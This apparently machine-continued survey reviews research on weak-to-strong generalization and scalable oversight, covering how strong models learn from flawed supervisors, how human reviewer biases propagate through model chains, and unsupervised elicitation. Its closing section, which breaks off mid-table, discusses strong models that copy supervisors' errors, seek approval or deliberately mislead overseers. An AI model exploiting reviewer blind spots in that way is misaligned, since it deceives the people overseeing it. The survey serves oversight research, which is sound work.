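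Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, where the model chooses between categories. This looks very useful for supervising research, because a supervisor could apparently measure how much the student had improved without any correct answers, just by counting how often the two disagree.

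The difficulty is the assumption that the truth lies within the student's reach. If it doesn't, the student may disagree with its supervisor because it has made a new mistake. Charikar and colleagues allow for this by adding a term that depends on how far the student's best possible predictions are from the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) writes the general form with a similar remainder, ε:

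student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The inequality guarantees an improvement only when the misfit is larger than ε. Someone who doesn't know the truth can measure the misfit but can't directly check whether the student's best predictions would be close to the truth. So the misfit is good evidence of improvement only if they already have reason to believe the student can get the answer right.

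The same theory explains why too much training is harmful. If the student reproduces all of its supervisor's judgements, the misfit is zero and so is the gain. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* that with unlimited weak labels and a perfect fit, the student falls back to its supervisor's level. More labels from the same supervisor therefore won't reliably improve the student. Stopping early and the confidence loss both help by preserving some of the student's disagreement with its supervisor.

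*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student, here a simple image-recognition network, can outperform its weak supervisor. Suppose a dog's face is easy to recognise and its tail is hard. The weak supervisor recognises only faces, so it has to guess when a picture shows only a tail. But it correctly labels pictures that show both, and the student can use these to learn what a tail looks like. The student then gets the tail-only pictures right, although its supervisor labelled half of them wrongly. If training continues until the student fits every label, including the wrong ones, it loses most of this benefit.

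This account depends on the supervisor labelling enough pictures that show both features. In research, the equivalent would be problems that people can judge in a familiar way and that also contain what the AI needs to learn to judge unfamiliar ones. Such problems may be rare in a field where people's existing ways of judging are mistaken.

A student can outperform its supervisor even when it is able to copy the supervisor perfectly. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) constructs such a case, in which the student fits every training label but still does better than the supervisor on new examples. The supervisor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, yet as the number of labels grows, the student goes from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. This happens because the student's representation emphasises the feature that matters and the supervisor's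 errors largely cancel out. This highly simplified mathematical model shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is common.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), the student can also improve on a supervisor that has overfitted to noise in its training data, because the student's more cautious training method smooths out some of that noise. Such gains may have little to do with hidden knowledge, so a positive PGR alone doesn't show whether the student has drawn on expertise its supervisor lacks or just averaged out some random errors.

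In large language models, however, earlier training does seem to be essential. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, taken during their initial training on text. Only students from later snapshots beat their supervisors. The paper's mathematical analysis also predicts that a student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by its supervisor's bias. Reliance on earlier training could make weak-to-strong results look too good if the training text already contained much of what the tests cover, a problem that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage.

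### Better labels still leave errors

A strong model that knows more than the weak model could benefit from correcting the weak model's labels before learning from them. This is called label refinement. In one version, researchers show the strong model a set of questions with the weak model's answers, ask it to write its own answer to each question, and train it on those new answers.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied whether this is the best anyone can do. They assume that a strong model has several ways of responding to a question and that the weak examples help it infer which one is wanted. Flawed examples shift the model towards the right way of responding, but it still gives some weight to the wrong ones, so its new answers differ from those of a properly trained model. More examples with the same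 flaws do not remove this error, and training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge on the right answers, by working out how the supervisor distorts them and reversing the distortion. They call it idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but they use it to show that current methods can be improved. Their experiment with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is consistent with this. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the weak models' answers. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on high-quality answers.

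Weak supervision is also a problem for reasoning models, because much of their training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that succeed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests training with few examples, with some incorrect rewards, and with substitute rewards based on the model's own outputs. Models that learned something general went through a long period in which their rewards and test scores rose together, while models whose rewards quickly reached a maximum had mostly memorised the training problems. Models were most likely to succeed if their written reasoning logically supported their answers before reinforcement learning began. The speed at which rewards rise is a more practical warning sign than PGR, because a supervisor can track it without an answer key for the test.

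### When the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground

Burns and colleagues drew the examples for the supervisor, the student and the final test from the same source. But someone who supervises new research has usually learned from older research, so they may judge the new work less accurately than anything they have been tested on.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this with images in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 distortions. Burns and colleagues had found gains in nearly every pairing of weak and strong models, so a forecast based on their results would have been wrong for more than half of the distortions.

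Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. It starts with examples on which they all agree, then adjusts how much weight each one gets as the student learns. On unfamiliar data it did over 30% better than the alternatives, and it usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without using correct answers to identify it. This would be valuable to an organisation with many human reviewers and no way to check them. However, if all the supervisors make the same mistake on an example, RAVEN treats the example as easy and trains on it from the start. It would therefore offer little protection against the error in the ten papers about scheming, where every reviewer overlooks a shared assumption.

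A change in the mix of familiar examples can limit how much a strong model gains from a weak model's labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may rely partly on the background. In their mathematical model, the student always improves with enough labels if unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. Experiments on image datasets supported this. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped when the proportions were far apart.

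The same weakness appears with preference data, a setting closer to AI alignment. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others about the same quality. The datasets differed in their prompts, reply styles and instructions for human raters. Students that did well on new examples from their own dataset often did much worse on the others, and neither ordinary training nor the confidence loss reliably fixed this. Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces general knowledge about good replies with habits that suit one dataset.

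The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations too far from where they were before training. The method with this penalty was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way on a helpfulness dataset beat its supervisor by 0.33 percentage points on that dataset and scored 2.61 points below the supervisor on another. The researchers discovered the shortfall because people had already labelled the second dataset. With work that nobody could label, they would have seen only the small gain.

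## Are a small model's mistakes like a human supervisor's mistakes?

When small models get an exam question wrong, about half the time they choose the wrong answer that students most often choose. But a strong model can probably learn to predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, and a model that can predict its supervisor's mistakes tends to copy them. If so, weak-to-strong experiments make supervision look more effective than it will be with human supervisors.

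### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose two supervisors each label 100 claims from research papers as sound or unsound, and each gets 80 right. The careless supervisor mislabels 20 claims at random. The biased supervisor accepts the 20 claims that rest on a certain faulty statistical test and judges the rest correctly. A strong student then trains on thousands of labels from one of them. Assume the student could learn to judge every claim correctly, so the strong ceiling is 100%.

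The careless supervisor labels about 80% of each kind of claim correctly. The student can't predict the errors, so the rule that best fits the labels is the true one. Even with just 25 labels for each kind of claim, the chance that most labels for a given kind are wrong is about 1 in 2,700. The student scores 100%, and PGR is (100 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 1. The biased supervisor's errors follow a pattern, and the rule that best fits its labels is to accept any claim that uses the faulty test. The student therefore scores 80%, and PGR is 0. Training on more labels would reinforce the error.

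Now suppose that 10 of a supervisor's errors are random slips and 10 come from the faulty test. The student scores 90%, and PGR is 0.5. In this simple case, PGR is the share of the supervisor's errors that are random. A real student also has knowledge from its earlier training, which might keep it from copying the errors that the faulty test put in the labels.

Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison with science questions. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of each question. The supervisor could use only some of the features in the representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student barely improved on the supervisor. The researchers then replaced these labels with correct answers and randomly flipped enough of them to match the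 supervisor's accuracy. The student did much better than these labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy, the student recovered only roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

Full language models trained on sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places varied widely in PGR. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When all the errors were on the longest questions, students soon learned to make the same errors. Students also copied a real small model's mistakes, but often only later in training. A small model's errors therefore seem harder to copy than a simple rule and easier than random noise. The experiments don't show where human errors would fall in this range.

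### Predicting what a reviewer would say

Burns and colleagues expect human errors to be easier to copy than a small model's, for a reason they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. If people then train such a model on their own judgements of research, it could learn to give the verdict a human reviewer would give, even when it could give a more accurate one. Theorists call such a model a human simulator. An honest model and a human simulator give the same answer when the reviewer is right, so the labels distinguish them only when the reviewer is wrong, and in those cases training on the labels favours the simulator.

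The students in the 2023 experiments had no such training in predicting small models, but they still copied some errors. With ordinary training, a student often agreed with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors and the training rewarded them for doing so.

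This trend would be very encouraging if it continued with human supervisors, since the most capable models would be the least likely to pick up our mistakes. But it could easily reverse. A large model has had little reason to learn the obscure pattern of a small model's mistakes. Its training text does, however, contain a great many human opinions, including mistaken ones, and larger models predict that text better.

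Burns and colleagues also made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict as the user's opinion, so the student could match its supervisor just by reading the question. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks. This test exaggerates the problem, because a future model would have to work out a reviewer's opinion for itself. Still, it suggests that the best results on these tasks depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

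One reply is that a model that has learned human biases could also correct for them. It might predict both that jargon will raise a reviewer's rating and that it won't improve the paper. Somerstep and colleagues' idealised procedure for reversing a supervisor's distortions would need this kind of knowledge. However, training on the ratings alone rewards the model for predicting the rating, so researchers would need another way to get the corrected answer from it.

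### Which mistakes do people make?

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models' wrong answers with students' in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* They collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions from subjects such as biology, mathematics and reading comprehension, with records of how often students had picked each option. Students got about 60% right on average. Each question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, picked it in about 51% of its errors, and larger models in up to 59%.

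The similarity between small and large models suggests that weak-to-strong researchers don't lose much realism by choosing a very small supervisor. But close to half of the models' errors differed from the most common human one. The comparison also covers only questions that the model got wrong, so it doesn't show whether models and people find the same questions difficult. In a preliminary test of this, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and compared the ranking with human difficulty ratings and with small models' confidence. The three measures agreed fairly well on mathematics problems but not on some of the language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

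Answering exam questions is also quite different from reviewing an AI's work, because a reviewer sees the AI's answer first. The reviewer is then subject to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues suspect that even highly trained judges will trust the model too much at first, since they may wonder why anyone would pay them to evaluate an incompetent one.

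Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. After talking to it, they raised the average probability they gave to the model's original answer from 53% to 81%. Someone who started undecided and shifted by the average amount would end up about 69% sure of a wrong answer, compared with 82% for a right one. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that when the AI was better than the people at a task, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

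Weak-to-strong experiments leave out supervisor errors that are influenced by the AI being supervised. The small model finishes its labels before the student trains on them, without access to the student's answers, so the student can't influence its mistakes. A human reviewer, however, is likely to err towards whatever the AI has just claimed. If an AI relies on a faulty statistical test and persuades the reviewer to accept it, the reviewer's approval trains the AI to repeat the mistake. Sandwiching experiments do capture this kind of error, because the participants talk to the model before they decide.

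Reviewers who know they don't understand something may do less harm than reviewers who wrongly think they do. If a reviewer is almost guessing, their errors will be close to random, and a student model could average them out as long as the reviewer is right slightly more often than wrong. Neural networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with 20 random labels for every correct one. The danger comes from reviewers who all misjudge the same kind of work.

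### Why a low error rate may not be enough

Even rare human errors can be dangerous if an AI's work concentrates on them. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute explains this problem for debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). In the debates he considers, the AIs break a hard question into many small ones, and a human answers the ones they dispute. Random human errors are manageable because asking enough questions can compensate for them. If people are consistently wrong about a topic, the debate has to reach the answer by a route that avoids that topic.

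Irving suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may then overrule the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. A claim can win only if the argument for it would still hold with that many mistakes, whichever questions they affect.

The human error rate, ε, depends on which questions are counted. If people would get 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, they are unreliable on 10,000 of them, and a debate that needs only 100 human answers could draw all 100 from that set. Trained debaters may well steer towards strange, rare questions, so an error rate measured on ordinary questions offers little protection. In the discussion that followed, a reader also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply was that researchers can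 estimate it where larger teams with more time and expertise can produce better answers. Otherwise, they might have to raise ε until the method stops being useful for research and then lower it slightly, which would base the safety margin on what the work can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong.

One group of researchers also built particular human weaknesses into an artificial supervisor, using a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to the good words on a list and away from the bad ones. The guesser is a simple program that picks words by their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. A second program, the overseer, estimates how well the clue will do, and the language model trains to get a high estimate. The researchers gave the overseer different flaws. A lazy overseer doesn't check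 all the good words, a negligent one overlooks some of the bad words, and a biased one misjudges how similar words are.

Different kinds of help fixed different flaws. A lazy overseer could do its job if the language model listed the words its clue was meant to suggest. A negligent overseer could rely on a critic, another model that pointed out bad words the guesser might pick. Neither kind of help corrected bias. These results followed directly from how the researchers had written the programs, so they are not much of a discovery. The approach is useful because researchers have to state which human weakness a method is supposed to make up for. A reviewer of the ten papers about scheming could have one AI read every page and another look for flaws, which would deal with laziness and negligence. But a reviewer with the wrong idea of what counts as good evidence would still accept the papers.

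### Doubt as a warning sign

A small model's confidence may match its accuracy better than a person's does. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were usually well calibrated, so answers given 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study, however, became overconfident with a model's help. A human supervisor's confidence might therefore be much less useful to the student model for identifying wrong labels.

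The strong model can be confidently wrong even when its weak supervisor is unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for such cases in two datasets where people had compared chatbot replies, mostly for harmlessness. They counted a case when the strong model gave the reply people preferred less than a 25% chance of being better, while the weak model gave it between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", but their measure can't distinguish deception from an ordinary mistake.

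Across eight combinations of dataset and training method, these cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the strong model's errors. They were most common where the strong model's confidence varied most between examples. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement learning, they made up a larger share of its errors on one dataset if the weak model had been trained by RLHF rather than on examples of preferred replies (45.7% against 1.9%), but a smaller share on the other dataset (7.3% against 16.2%). Osooli and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they tested only eight combinations, all with Llama models.

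The findings are still a reason to be cautious about using one small model to represent weak supervisors in general. If two ways of training the same kind of weak model can change its blind spots this much, a human supervisor's blind spots could easily be different again. A reviewer who hasn't noticed the assumption shared by ten papers will probably feel no doubt about it, so checking only the judgements reviewers were unsure of would miss the problem.

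### Replacing the small model with children

Burns and colleagues propose a direct check in which third-grade pupils, aged eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models. If the results looked similar to those with small models as supervisors, the difference between human errors and model errors would matter less. No one appears to have published such a study. Bowman and colleagues came closer than most by using adult non-experts, but they didn't train a model on the answers, so they couldn't measure whether a student model would copy those people's mistakes.

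To test whether a small model's mistakes are like a human's, researchers could collect labels from adult non-experts on a subject with known answers, find a small model with the same accuracy, and train one copy of a strong model on each set of labels. If the copy trained on human labels had a much lower PGR and repeated more of its supervisor's errors, that would be good evidence that imitation saliency is a serious problem. A third set of labels with the same number of random errors would show how much of any improvement comes from averaging out noise. Even one such comparison would help researchers interpret the many experiments that involve no people.

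Non-experts would still be an imperfect substitute for scientists. A child's wrong answer to a science question contradicts what most adults have written, so a strong model has learned from plenty of text that supports the right answer. When a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, the text supports the mistake too.

### When each model supervises the next

Much of this would matter less if people didn't have to supervise the strongest models themselves. With bootstrapping, people would supervise only the first model in a chain, and each model would supervise the next. After the first step, the weak supervisor would be a model, so weak-to-strong experiments would be small versions of the actual procedure. OpenAI planned to use bootstrapping at the time of the original experiments, and doing it in small steps helped in its chess experiments.

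Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls a version of this plan very good in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but doubts that it removes the difficulty. While people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether its behaviour was acceptable, they can correct the model and try again. Hubinger judged that models were still at that stage in November 2025, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how models will behave after it. Once people can't check, developers have to align a model without knowing whether they have succeeded, which Hubinger calls "one-shotting" alignment. The best evidence would then come from testing the training procedure beforehand on models with known, deliberately created flaws. Weak-to-strong experiments could serve a similar purpose, because they also let researchers test a procedure on problems whose answers they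 know.

In the discussion of the essay, one critic compared the plan to a proof by induction, in which each good model helps to align the next. The critic thought that the sandwiching results of Bowman and colleagues already showed that this step works. Others replied that those results depended on the participants knowing things the model didn't, which won't last once AI is better at everything. Hubinger also argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next will widen. Someone else answered that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but their ratings in head-to-head comparisons have risen at a fairly steady rate. Neither measures how many of its successor's mistakes a model can catch, which is what matters here.

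Using a model as the supervisor also creates its own problems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models with shared weights, data and training methods may make more closely correlated mistakes than people do. The 2023 experiments reproduce some of this overlap, because the supervisor and the student had the same general architecture and learned from the same text. But the students furthest ahead of their supervisors copied the fewest errors, and a chain in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one loses that advantage. A new model may also have been trained on much of its predecessor's writing, which would make the predecessor easier to imitate as a supervisor.

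People would still supervise the first model in the chain. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that this is manageable, because the first automated researcher only needs to be about as good at alignment research as its human supervisors, who are experts in the field and can read its work. In 2023, Burns and colleagues, including Leike, expected the first model able to automate this research to already be superhuman in important ways. Even if Leike's newer view is right, experts can share a blind spot with an AI that learned from their papers. A reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field run by copies of one model would lose this protection.

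The supervisor with 10 random slips and 10 errors from a faulty test shows how a human mistake could persist through a chain of models. The first model averages out the slips but learns to repeat the test's errors, so it gets 90 claims right. It then labels claims for the second model, which also gets 90 right because the labels contain no random slips to average out. Every later model gets the same score unless something else leads it to reject the test's results. From the second model on, each model would agree perfectly with its supervisor, and a developer without an answer key might take that agreement as a sign that the chain was working.

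## Is it easier to draw out what today's strong models know?

It is probably easier to draw out what today's strong models know than it will be with superhuman models, at least on the tasks most of these experiments use. The strong model's training text usually contained many human answers to similar questions, and on several tasks researchers can get almost the same performance from it without correct labels as with them. The researchers also have an answer key, which helps them choose a method and decide when to stop training. Someone supervising work beyond human ability may have neither advantage.

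### Pointing at a task the model already knows

The first advantage is pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues used simple science questions as one of their language tasks, and they think GPT-4's training text very likely included similar questions. If so, the model doesn't have to learn any science from the weak labels. It only has to learn from them to judge whether an answer is correct, rather than whether it is well written.

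Labels with many mistakes can still draw out what a model knows. Suppose a model could sort answers either by whether they are true or by whether they sound scientific, and the two methods disagree on 20 training questions. If the supervisor independently has a 70% chance of being right on each of these, there is about a 95% chance that most of its labels on them will be correct. Because training only has to select one of the two methods, the model can then become far more accurate than its supervisor. This fails if scientific-sounding answers usually fool the supervisor, because most of the labels will then match the wrong method. It also fails if the model has no existing way of recognising the truth, because there is then no correct method for the labels to select.

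Superhuman knowledge may be more like this last case. A model might acquire it through reinforcement learning, without reading any text that states it. Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic.

### How near the surface was the knowledge?

Burns and colleagues looked for signs of this on seven language tasks by comparing finetuning, which trains the model further, with five-shot prompting, which only puts five worked examples before the question. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes. But for the largest models, prompting with correctly labelled examples was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks, so the relevant knowledge was fairly easy to draw out.

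The strong model still did worse when the weak model labelled the five examples than when the labels were correct, and it did better with stronger supervisors. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting should work best on tasks that resemble text the model has already seen. Good prompting results today may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a prompt will elicit superhuman knowledge.

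Yao and colleagues' tests on snapshots of partly trained models also suggest that much depends on what the model has learned before the supervisor labels anything. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could read a concept from each snapshot's internal representations. For the Pythia model and judgements of harmlessness, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in how well the students later did with weak labels.

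*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which models learned to match biomedical terms with their catalogue codes. Among terms missing from the training examples, finetuning almost never helped with the 338 that the model showed no sign of knowing. It was much more likely to help with the 40 that the model showed some sign of knowing. But catalogue codes are arbitrary, so nobody could work out an unfamiliar one, whereas a skill such as checking an argument might carry over to cases that no text describes.

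### Removing the weak supervisor

If the strong model already knows the task, it may not need a supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, test this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds and revises labels to increase this score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

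Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. For example, if honesty is labelled as more harmless than lying, the model will predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, because both labels fit a concept the model already has. The penalty for contradictions stops ICM from raising the score by giving every statement the same label.

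The researchers then trained models on ICM's labels. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the model scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On recognising common misconceptions, it scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on ordinary human labels. Training on ICM's labels also worked better than training on correct labels with random errors added at the same rate, so the results weren't just due to training being robust to noisy labels.

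Wen and colleagues also used ICM in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. EPFL's *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* describes another method that uses no labels and often performs as well as methods that use correct labels.

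The closest thing to a superhuman task in these experiments was guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% with either ICM or correct labels. This shows that researchers can elicit an ability that human labellers lack. But much web text identifies its author, so the model may have learned the pattern from examples that included the answer.

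Wen and colleagues think prior exposure to the test material is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the data for the Claude assistant were not in its original training text. This is a good reply to the worry that a model has memorised the test. Pretraining leakage is harder to rule out, because it only requires the model to have seen people do similar tasks.

ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A supervisor's labels would have been essential here, even if some were wrong.

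### How much did the labels contribute?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that simple methods can produce much of the improvement on such tasks. They measured the gap in performance between prompts with no examples and prompts with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of this gap. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%.

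Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. This makes PGR harder to interpret, because a student may beat its supervisor mainly because training clarified the task. A comparison with randomly labelled examples would help to separate this effect from what the supervisor's judgement added. Correct labels did matter on the mathematics solutions, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

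The strong ceiling may also be too low. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the accuracy of models trained on correct labels rose by around ten points, while the methods without labels improved less or not at all. The researchers suggest that the models learned something new from the larger training runs. A method that matches a ceiling set with 2,000 labels may therefore have elicited only the most accessible part of what the model could do.

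*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls such methods unsupervised on their own but semi-supervised as part of the whole training process. Someone using ICM supplies no labels, but the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Good results without a supervisor therefore do not rule out pretraining leakage, and may even depend on it.

### A model that never saw the labels

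The best evidence that leakage doesn't explain everything comes from experiments with images. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to supervise two DINO models, which had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on each DINO model's representation of them. They then tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

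| | Smaller DINO model | Larger DINO model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the weak supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet, although their earlier training included no labels. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require a model to have been trained on examples of people performing the task.

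It is less clear how far this extends to research. Pictures of the same kind of animal look alike, so a model can learn to group them without knowing the animal's name. Research papers may not divide so obviously into sound and unsound. The larger model also recovered a smaller share of the gap, even though it gained more points.

### When truth is not the easiest thing to find

Most tests of unsupervised elicitation use tasks on which the model can easily pick out the truth, or whatever else researchers want to elicit. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made this harder by adding a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation instead usually changed accuracy by less than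 five points.

In another test, the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Methods trained on easy questions with known answers had similar problems. Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic.

A weak supervisor could help here by pointing the model towards the truth, as long as the supervisor's own mistakes don't also follow political leaning. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show how often this would work. The results do show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still base its answers on something else.

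### What the answer key makes possible

The answer key also lets researchers discard methods that fail. Burns and colleagues tried about ten methods besides their main ones, including several ways of limiting how much the student changes during training, and most gave little or no improvement. They held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to guard against choosing methods that suited only the models and tasks they had already examined, but they still needed correct answers to find out which methods worked.

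A method can help with one supervisor and hurt with another, even on the same task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the confidence loss on yes-or-no reading questions. It raised PGR from 0.18 to 0.33 when the supervisor was somewhat weaker than the student, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 when the supervisor was much weaker, which means the student did worse than its supervisor. A researcher who had no correct answers to check against might have used the method in both cases.

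Researchers can also use the answer key to decide when to stop training. In reward modelling, stopping when the student scored best against the correct answers typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues note that these peak scores may be slightly too high, since picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones.

Correct answers can also leak into an experiment that is meant to work without them. In the test on common misconceptions, ICM's check for contradictions required answers to the same question to get the same label if they were all true or all false. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this rule uses the answer key. If a model knows that one wrong answer is false, the check can force it to reject the other wrong answers too, including ones it was unsure about.

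Some of Canavan and colleagues' methods sorted statements into two groups without identifying which group was true. The researchers used the key for this even smaller decision, picking whichever assignment scored better. Without this help, a method could sort every statement perfectly and still report all the true ones as false.

A model can also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train simple classifiers that read answers from the strong model's internal representations. The classifiers' average accuracy was 72% on the original model. After the model had been trained on weak labels, it rose to 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. Training on weak labels had made the knowledge easier to extract, but training the classifiers still required correct labels.

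### Working without a key

One substitute is to stop training when the student agrees best with the supervisor's labels on new examples, but this lost most of the benefit on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues also suggest checks that don't require correct answers, such as whether the student's answers are consistent with each other and whether it needs only a small change to give them. But a false theory that people often repeat could pass both checks.

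Shrivastava and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce ICM's results on chatbot replies. The accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They could see the drop because they had the answers. They argue that reporting only the peak would be unfair, since someone using the method for its intended purpose would have no reliable way to know when to stop.

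Another possibility is to use known answers from other tasks. Lang, Huang and Li used them to train a model to predict when its own answers would be right. On new tasks, they kept the strong model's answer where this predicted confidence was high and used adjusted weak labels elsewhere. On science questions, with a GPT-2 supervisor, this raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.65. A supervisor could use such a method without answers to the new task, provided that the model can still predict there when it will be right.

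That condition is hard to check. Canavan and colleagues trained one method on simple comparisons of numbers and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a malicious example above a safe one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 50% for guessing. In the discussion of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, someone warned that training on easy examples does not work very well when the harder ones are different enough.

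Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on tasks that reproduce the difficulties expected in real use. They warn that a method can otherwise fail without anyone noticing until it causes serious harm. Researchers could make such tests more realistic by choosing the method and the stopping point before anyone looks at the answers, then scoring the result only once. The score would then reflect any bad choices they made without the answers.

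## What if the stronger model is trying to mislead its supervisor?

Most weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments use cooperative models, so a supervision method that works in them may fail on a model that is trying to mislead its supervisor. A few researchers have tried students with a conflicting goal, students trained to win approval, and models told to play against their overseer. Oversight usually looked worse in these experiments, although some of the evidence is weaker than the papers' titles suggest. Tests on recent models show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it believes its grader rewards.

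### Four kinds of student

A strong student can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. It can also copy the answer its supervisor would give, even when it could have given a better one. Training may have rewarded it for looking right, so it learned habits that win approval whether or not its answers are true. Or it may mislead on purpose, because a false answer serves some aim of its own. The same model may give wrong answers for different reasons on different questions.

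| Student | Where its errors tend to fall | Experiments that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | On questions it finds hard | Nearly all of them |
| Copies its supervisor | Wherever the supervisor is wrong | Weak-to-strong experiments |
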